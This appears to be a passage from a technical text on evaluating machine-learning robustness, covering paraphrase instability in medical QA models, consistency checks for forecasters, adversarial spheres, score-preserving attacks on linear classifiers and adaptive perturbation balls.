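Alkaeed and colleagues added a clinician to the checks. They took 200 multiple-choice questions from the medical datasets MedQA and DiagnosisQA and had GPT-4o-mini reword each one in ten ways, such as expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday language. They did not allow the model to change negations, doses, numbers or the severity of a disease.

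At least two of three inference models had to accept a rewording in both directions, which left 1,776 of the 2,000. Two language models and the clinician then reviewed these separately. The language models rejected 23, the clinician restored 8 of them, and 1,761 remained. The checks removed 12% of the rewordings, even though the instructions were strict. Some of the 224 that the inference models rejected may have been valid, since the clinician reviewed only those that passed.

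The study tested 16 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, some general and some with medical training. Depending on the model and dataset, 7% to 17% of the rewordings changed the chosen answer. The study also measured worst-case instability, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in some wordings and wrongly in others. Medical training didn't consistently improve either measure.

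On MedQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B had the lowest worst-case instability of the general models, at 15%, and MedQwen2.5-1.5B had the lowest of the medical models, at 20%. They were also the two least accurate models, each answering 29% of the five-option questions correctly. The most accurate model, Qwen3-8B-Biomedical, answered 72% correctly but had the highest instability, at 37%. This is partly because a switch from one wrong option to another doesn't count as instability, so a model that is usually wrong has fewer chances to be counted as unstable.

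Combining original accuracy with the number of mixed results gives a better comparison. Qwen3-8B-Biomedical answered 72 of the 100 MedQA questions correctly in the original wording, and 37 questions had mixed results. It was right on every wording of at least 35 questions, which is the number left if all 37 were among the 72. The most it can have been is 63, because only 28 questions were wrong originally and so at least 9 of the 37 were among the 72. The same reasoning gives 14 to 29 questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Qwen3-8B-Biomedical was therefore reliably right on more questions than Qwen2.5-1.5B, even though it had the worst stability score and Qwen2.5-1.5B had the best.

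The scores also depend on how the evaluator runs the model. To save memory, Alkaeed and colleagues stored the models' weights with 4 bits each. For LLaMA3.1-8B on DiagnosisQA, worst-case instability was 20% in this format and 12% at 16 bits. A developer who deploys the full-precision version can't assume the published figure applies.

### Questions whose answers nobody can check

All three paraphrase studies had reference answers, but evaluators have none when a model is better at a task than any available expert, or when the answer depends on future events. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) address such cases in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They apply metamorphic testing to decisions that people can't verify, by looking for sets of a model's answers that can't all be right.

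The researchers tested models on evaluating chess positions, forecasting events and making legal judgements. Chess has the clearest rule for consistency. Once neither side can castle, reflecting the board left to right doesn't change who is winning, so a reliable engine should give both positions the same value. The researchers found that a chess engine stronger than any human player sometimes gave opposite assessments of equivalent positions, so at least one assessment in each pair was wrong.

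When asked to forecast sports records, GPT-4 predicted that they would get better and then worse, which a record can't do. In the legal task, a model granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the criminal record. The relation tested here, that an added felony shouldn't help a defendant get bail, is weaker than the other two because it rests on a view of how judges ought to decide, not on logic or the rules of a game.

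Many of these checks allow the correct answer to change. For example, moving a deadline later can raise the correct probability that an event happens by then, but can't lower it. The evaluator needs to know only the direction of the change, which is often much easier to establish than either answer.

### Two probabilities that contradict each other

Suppose a model gives a 40% probability that a person will land on Mars by the end of 2035, and a 30% probability that it will happen by the end of 2040. Any landing by 2035 is also a landing by 2040, so the second probability can't be lower than the first. An evaluator can therefore tell in 2026 that at least one forecast is wrong.

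The contradiction also gives a minimum size for the error. If the correct probabilities are p for 2035 and q for 2040, then p is at most q, and

(0.40 − p) + (q − 0.30) = 0.10 + (q − p) ≥ 0.10

The two errors add up to at least 10 percentage points, so at least one forecast is off by 5 or more, but the evaluator can't tell which. The correct values might be 40% and 45%, in which case only the second forecast is wrong, or 25% and 30%, in which case only the first is.

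A stronger conclusion holds whatever the correct probabilities are. Forecasters often measure error by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows the total squared error of the two forecasts in the contradictory pair and in each of two consistent pairs.

| What happens | 40% and 30% | 35% and 35% | 1% and 2% |
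|---|---|---|---|
| Landing by 2035 | 0.850 | 0.845 | 1.941 |
| Landing from 2036 to 2040 | 0.650 | 0.545 | 0.961 |
| No landing by 2040 | 0.250 | 0.245 | 0.001 |

The pair of forecasts 35% and 35% has a lower error than the contradictory pair 40% and 30% whatever happens, so the contradictory pair is provably not the best available forecast. But a consistent forecast can still be bad. The pair 1% and 2% is also consistent, and it has by far the largest error of the three if someone lands on Mars by 2035.

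The proof requires that both questions define a landing the same way and that the model has the same information when it answers each one. If the first question counts any landing and the second counts only a mission whose crew returns safely, answers of 40% and 30% don't contradict each other. Checking the wording matters as much here as in a paraphrase test.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built a larger set of such tests in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. A program generates forecasting questions, combines them into related sets and checks the model's probabilities for contradictions. One measure of a contradiction is the risk-free profit a trader could make from it. In the Mars example, the trader sells the model a contract for 40 cents that pays one dollar if someone lands by 2035, and buys one from it for 30 cents that pays one dollar if someone lands by 2040.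 The trader gains 10 cents from these two trades. If someone lands by 2035, both contracts pay out and the payments cancel. If the first landing is after 2035 but by 2040, the trader gains another dollar. If no one lands by 2040, neither contract pays.

Testing some of these relations detects a forecaster that gives the same answer every time, which a plain consistency test can't do. A model that assigns 50% to everything passes the Mars check. But if A has a probability of 50%, and B has a probability of 50% given A, then the probability of both must be 25%. The model assigns 50% to that too, so it violates this relation.

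Paleka and colleagues also compared consistency scores with forecasting accuracy on questions whose outcomes later became known. More consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores, so the checks can indicate early which model forecasts better. This correlation could weaken if developers adjusted their models' forecasts to pass the checks. For example, changing 40% and 30% to 35% and 35% removes the contradiction, but in two of the three outcomes it reduces the total error by only 0.005.

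## Building tests in which the perturbed input has a known label

Contradictory forecasts prove that a model is wrong somewhere, but they don't reveal the correct probability. Evaluators who control the task or the perturbation may know the true label, c(x'). They can invent a task with a known labelling rule, or edit real inputs only in ways that can't affect the label. A weaker option is to adjust the perturbation ball around each input so that the original label should still be correct inside it.

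### Two spheres with a known rule

The two concentric spheres that Jacobsen and colleagues used to demonstrate excessive invariance come from *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. To create an input, a program draws 500 random numbers from a normal distribution and divides each by the length of the vector they form, which puts the point on the inner sphere, with radius 1. It then multiplies half of the points by 1.3 to move them to the outer sphere. A point's distance from the center determines its label.

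An ordinary attack would move the point off the spheres, where it has no label. A point of length 1.1, for example, lies on neither sphere. Gilmer and colleagues therefore changed projected gradient descent to rescale the point to its original length after every step. The attack can move a point anywhere on the inner sphere, but c(x') always equals c(x). If the model classified the original point correctly, every changed prediction is a real error.

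A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. With 95% confidence, its error rate is therefore below about 1.5 in 10 million. Yet the attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Label changes can't explain any of these failures, though they may explain many of those counted on CIFAR-10.

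Gilmer and colleagues also prove that errors must lie close to most points even if they are rare. If p is the accuracy on the inner sphere and n the number of dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. The proof starts from the set of errors that would be furthest from the other points on average. This set is a cap, like the region around one pole of a globe. In n dimensions, a random point's height above the equator has a standard deviation of only 1/√n, or 0.045 for n = 500. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere therefore begins about 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.10, above the equator, and nearly all points lie close to the equator. To double this distance, the error rate has to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs,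 and the distances they could measure were close to this limit.

For one of the designs, the evaluator can check the entire sphere without an attack. This network's decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

where z₁ to z₅₀₀ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. If a coefficient is above 1, the network misclassifies the inner-sphere point on that axis. If it is below 1/1.3², or 0.59, the network misclassifies the outer-sphere point. The network is perfect exactly when all 500 coefficients lie between these values. After training on 50 million points, they all did. After training on one million, the network still made no errors on 20 million test points, but at least 325 coefficients were outside the range.

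These results are certain for the spheres but may not apply to real images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the images, with an average distance of 6.59 from an image to the set. An ordinary network they trained misclassified 0.7% of the images, and the average distance from an image to its nearest error was only 1.3. At a similar error rate, the geometry of MNIST therefore allows much more robustness than this network achieved. A likely reason is that MNIST images vary far more in some directions than in others, while a sphere is the same in every direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise concludes that the bound for spheres probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

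A method can also succeed on the spheres because of their unusual geometry. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and two on different spheres about 1.64. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that connects any two points separated by less than a threshold set slightly above 1.41. This links the inner points to each other and leaves the outer ones isolated. Features computed from these connections give a robust classifier on the spheres, while other common methods don't. But photographs of cats aren't all the same distance apart, so this success is weak evidence that the method would work on CIFAR-10.

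### Score-preserving attacks on linear models

Researchers can also calculate the true label when a linear classifier defines it. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and predicts the positive class if the score is above zero. The researcher chooses the weights w of the classifier that defines the true labels, called the target, then trains a model with its own weights v on examples labelled by the target.

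Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, study perturbations δ that meet two conditions:

- The model's prediction changes: h(x + δ) ≠ h(x).
- The target's score stays the same: w·(x + δ) = w·x.

They call such a perturbation a consistent attack. "Consistent" here doesn't mean that predictions stay unchanged, so "score-preserving attack" is a clearer name.

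The second condition simplifies to w·δ = 0, which means that the perturbation is at right angles to w. Now split the model's weights v into a part parallel to w and a part v⊥ at right angles to it. The perturbation has no effect on the parallel part, so it changes the model's score by v⊥·δ. If δ has a Euclidean length of at most ε, this change is greatest when δ points along v⊥ or directly against it, and its size is then ε‖v⊥‖. To change the prediction, it has to cancel the model's score v·x. A score-preserving attack therefore exists exactly when

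ε ‖v⊥‖ ≥ |v·x|

if a score of zero counts as a changed prediction. An ordinary attack can use all of the model's weights, so it needs only ε‖v‖ ≥ |v·x|. If the model's weights are exactly parallel to the target's, v⊥ is zero and no score-preserving attack works at any ε.

In two dimensions, let w = (1, 0), so that the true label is positive whenever the first coordinate is positive. Let v be the unit vector (0.8, 0.6), so v⊥ = (0, 0.6). The model gives the points A = (1, −0.5) and B = (0.1, 0.7) a score of 0.5 each and classifies both correctly. The table shows how far each point has to move.

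| Smallest perturbation that | Point A | Point B |
|---|---|---|
| changes the prediction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| changes the prediction and keeps the true label | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| changes the prediction and keeps the target's score | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| leads to any wrong answer | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The shortest ordinary attack moves A to (0.6, −0.8), where the model's score is zero. A slightly longer step changes the prediction while the true label stays positive, so the model makes a real error. A score-preserving attack can't use this point because the target's score has fallen from 1 to 0.6. That attack can change only the second coordinate, so it must move A by 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 to bring the model's score to zero.

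The same ordinary attack moves B to (−0.3, 0.4), where the true label is negative, so a model that changes its answer there is right. To cause an error without changing the true label, an adversary has to move B by 0.71, to a point next to (0, 0).

With a limit of 0.6, the ordinary attack succeeds on both points, label-preserving perturbations cause an error on one, and the score-preserving attack succeeds on neither. This order holds in general. An unchanged target score guarantees an unchanged true label, but the label can also stay the same when the score changes, so the score-preserving attack searches only some of the label-preserving perturbations. Vilucchio and colleagues describe their measure as a lower bound on vulnerability to label-preserving perturbations. The standard robust error is an upper bound because the ordinary attack searches the whole ball.

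These bounds don't account for excessive invariance, which is why B is so low in the last row of the table. After a move of 0.11 to (−0.01, 0.7), the true label is negative but the model still predicts "positive". Neither attack searches for this error, but an evaluator who knows w can find it with another attack that changes the true label while keeping the prediction the same.

Vilucchio and colleagues also show that, for normally distributed inputs and labels without noise, the lower bound (the error under score-preserving attacks) is at least ρ = ‖v⊥‖/‖v‖ times the upper bound (the standard robust error). In the example, ρ is 0.6, so if the standard robust error is 30%, the error under label-preserving perturbations is between 18% and 30%.

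Their formulas, like the sphere experiment, show that models can be vulnerable when inputs have many dimensions, even if no label changes. If the inputs have a typical length of 1, the perturbation limit is 0.1 and ρ is 0.6, a score-preserving attack exists for 15% of inputs in 10 dimensions and 94% in 1,000 dimensions.

Even with known labels, the conclusion can depend on how the evaluator treats inputs that the model misclassifies before the attack. Vilucchio and colleagues trained a two-layer network on data with between 1,000 and 16,000 features. As the number of features grew, the share of inputs that the network misclassified under a score-preserving attack fell, but the share that the attack turned from right to wrong rose.

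They also applied the method to MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1. They trained a linear classifier as a "teacher" and used its outputs as the true labels, so c(x') is known for every perturbed input. But a person might read the digit differently. Such a test measures how much a model's labels differ from the teacher's, and people still have to check how often the teacher is right.

### Edits that can't affect the label

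Real data rarely come with a formula for c, but there may be a good reason why a particular edit can't change the label. A program is malware because of what it does when it runs. Adding bytes that the program never reads or executes doesn't change what it does, so the edited file is still malware, and a detector that classifies it as harmless is wrong. This is true however many bytes are added, so the evaluator doesn't need to choose a radius.

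The padding in Ibrahim and Salama's test of encrypted files works the same way. The label is the method that produced the original file, and adding 16 zero bytes afterwards can't change that. Another example is renaming a variable throughout a piece of code when the task is to predict what the code computes.

An edit meant to preserve a program's behaviour sometimes changes it. For example, some programs check their own size or contents and will not run if anything has changed. The evaluator can test for this by running the original and the edited program in an isolated environment and comparing what they do. Matching behaviour is good evidence that the edit preserved behaviour, but not proof, because a program may act only on a certain date or after a certain command. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike, though a proof may be possible for one narrow kind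 of edit.

Suppose a detector recognises 950 of 1,000 malicious programs before the edits and 700 of those 950 afterwards. Of the 250 newly missed programs, 20 no longer work in the test runs. "Harmless" may be the correct label for these 20, so the evaluator should exclude them and report 230 failures. An attacker might know other edits that cause more failures, so 230 is a minimum.

To detect excessive invariance, an evaluator needs edits that change the label in a known way, because edits that preserve the label can't reveal it. In a word problem about the cost of five tickets, raising the ticket price from 3 to 4 euros changes the correct answer from 15 to 20, so a model that still answers 15 is wrong. A program can make thousands of such changes and calculate the new answers.

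Few edits to photographs are as clearly label-preserving. A mirrored picture of a cat still shows a cat, but a mirrored "b" is a "d". Even for cats, we can assume the label is unchanged only for mirroring, not for the millions of small pixel changes available to an attack.

### Balls that adapt to the data

For photographs, some researchers have kept the perturbation ball but let the dataset determine its size or shape. They try to leave out the perturbed inputs for which the inherited label would be wrong, rather than assign a new label to x'.

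*Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (Kim, Parviainen and Malde, 2020) adds one condition to the usual limit ε on the size of the perturbation. The perturbed input must also be closer to the original point than to any other point in the dataset, which places it inside the original point's Voronoi cell. In the paper's example, (1, 1) belongs to class A and (2, 1) to class B. Under the limit ε = 1 alone, the ball around the first point includes the second, so a classifier that labels both correctly fails the test. The Voronoi cells meet halfway between the points, so neither point can be an adversarial example for the other.

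If ε is less than half the smallest distance between any two data points, the cells exclude nothing and the score is unchanged. If ε grows without limit, the highest-scoring classifier gives every input the label of its nearest data point. Kim and colleagues conclude that their score measures agreement with this nearest-neighbour classifier. The method therefore takes the nearest neighbour's label as the true label.

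Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, give each input x its own radius. Ideally, this would be the radius of the largest ball around x in which the best possible classifier gives a single answer. A model passes if it is right at x and gives the same answer throughout that ball. The best possible classifier makes no additional errors under this test, but nobody knows what that classifier is for photographs.

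They therefore also define a version that needs only a labelled dataset. The radius at x is c·ρ(x), where ρ(x) is the distance from x to the nearest example with a different label and c is a constant of at most 1/2. If two examples with different labels are a distance D apart, each has a radius of at most D/2, so their balls can't overlap.

A dataset of four points shows why one radius may not suit every input. The points (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) have one label, and the points (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2) have the other. A classifier that changes its answer at a height of 1 classifies all four correctly and passes a test with a fixed radius of 0.1. But its boundary is 0.1 from (1, 0.9), while the nearest point with the other label is 1.1 away. With c = 1/2, the adaptive radius is 0.1 for the two points on the left and 0.55 for the two on the right. The classifier fails the adaptive test at (1, 0.9),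 so its error is 25%. A boundary that rises towards the right could pass at all four points.

On some image datasets, a perturbation of half the distance to another class can change the true label. On MNIST, the adaptive radius with c = 1/2 is at least 0.37, but Tramèr and colleagues' program changed how people read some digits by altering the images by at most 0.3. The Voronoi method has the same problem, because these altered images are closer to their originals than to any training image of another digit.

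On CIFAR-10, where training images of different classes are at least 54 levels apart, the radius would be at least 27 levels. That is also too large, since 25 levels were enough to change people's answers in the study that Tramèr and colleagues cite. Voronoi cells wouldn't help either at the usual limit of 8 levels. An image that close to one training image is at least 46 levels from every training image of another class, so no boundary between classes passes through the ball.

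An evaluator could choose a smaller c, but would need human labels to know which value is small enough. More data would help in principle, because the nearest example of another class would then be closer to where the true label changes. Chowdhury and Urner prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on points from their balls becomes accurate with enough data, but their theorem requires more than 3^d examples in d dimensions, which is over 10^1465 for CIFAR-10.

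*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* adapts the shape of the ball as well as its size. Its measure, Projected Displacement, compares a perturbation with the directions from x to training images of other classes. If x̃ is one of these images and u the direction from x to x̃, with length 1, the threat of a perturbation δ is

threat = the largest value of (δ·u) / (½ ‖x̃ − x‖) over all x̃

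Negative values count as zero. A threat of 1 means the perturbation covers half the distance towards an image of another class. Suppose x is at (0, 0) and the only image of another class is at (2, 0). A move to (0.9, 0) has a threat of 0.9, while a larger move to (0, 5) has a threat of zero. The permitted region can therefore include blur and noise that change many pixels by a large amount.

An exact version uses the distance to the true class boundary instead of half the distance to the training image. A perfect classifier then always passes at a threat of up to 1, but finding this boundary requires the true labels, which the evaluator lacks. The factor of one half in the practical version is a heuristic.

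The experiments apply 150 combinations of corruption type and strength to ImageNet photographs and treat all of them as label-preserving. At a limit of 1, the measure admits most of the corruptions and excludes replacing a photograph with an image from another class. But no one checked the labels of the corrupted images, and the paper states that the strongest weather and digital effects tend to remove most of the signal.

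The paper also tests six ImageNet models from RobustBench with a pixel limit of 16/255, four times the usual one. Adding the Projected Displacement limit raised the best model's accuracy under attack from 25% to 32%. The last-placed model's accuracy rose from 4% to 17%, which moved it up to fifth.

These gains don't show that label changes had lowered the original scores. As the paper describes the test, the threat limit was also 16/255, or 0.063, instead of 1. Perturbations could then cover only about 3% of the distance towards an image of another class, so the limit probably excluded many perturbations that kept the label. The attack may also have been too weak, because the evaluators ran AutoAttack with only the pixel limit and then moved its results into the smaller region, which can undo a successful attack. An attack designed for that region might find more failures.

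### Choosing a test for a given task

If a written rule determines the label, the evaluator can compute c(x') and report true-label accuracy. In the fever example, every perturbed temperature has a known label, as long as the perturbation represents a real change in the patient's temperature and not a faulty reading.

For malware, program code and mathematical problems, edits with a known effect on the label are usually the best choice. The evaluator should use some edits that preserve the label and some that change it, and report the two results separately. A detector that calls every file malicious would pass all the label-preserving edits to malware but fail when the evaluator removes the harmful part of a program.

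Invented tasks are more useful for comparing training methods than for approving a model for use. A method that fails on the spheres has a real weakness, since every label there is certain. Success may depend on their geometry, so researchers should repeat the test on a second task with a different structure. Linear models are a good choice for this second test because a formula often gives the size of the error, which makes mistakes in the attack program easier to find.

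For photographs and freely worded text, none of these methods can replace human labels. A small fixed radius with a label audit is safer than an adaptive ball whose assumption nobody has checked. Projected Displacement could still help evaluators choose which attacked images people should label first, since a high threat may mean the label has changed. An evaluator who publishes a score for adaptive balls should name the dataset, the distance measure and the constant c or its equivalent. Adding examples to the dataset can shrink the balls around the existing ones, so a model's score on these inputs may rise even though the model hasn't changed.
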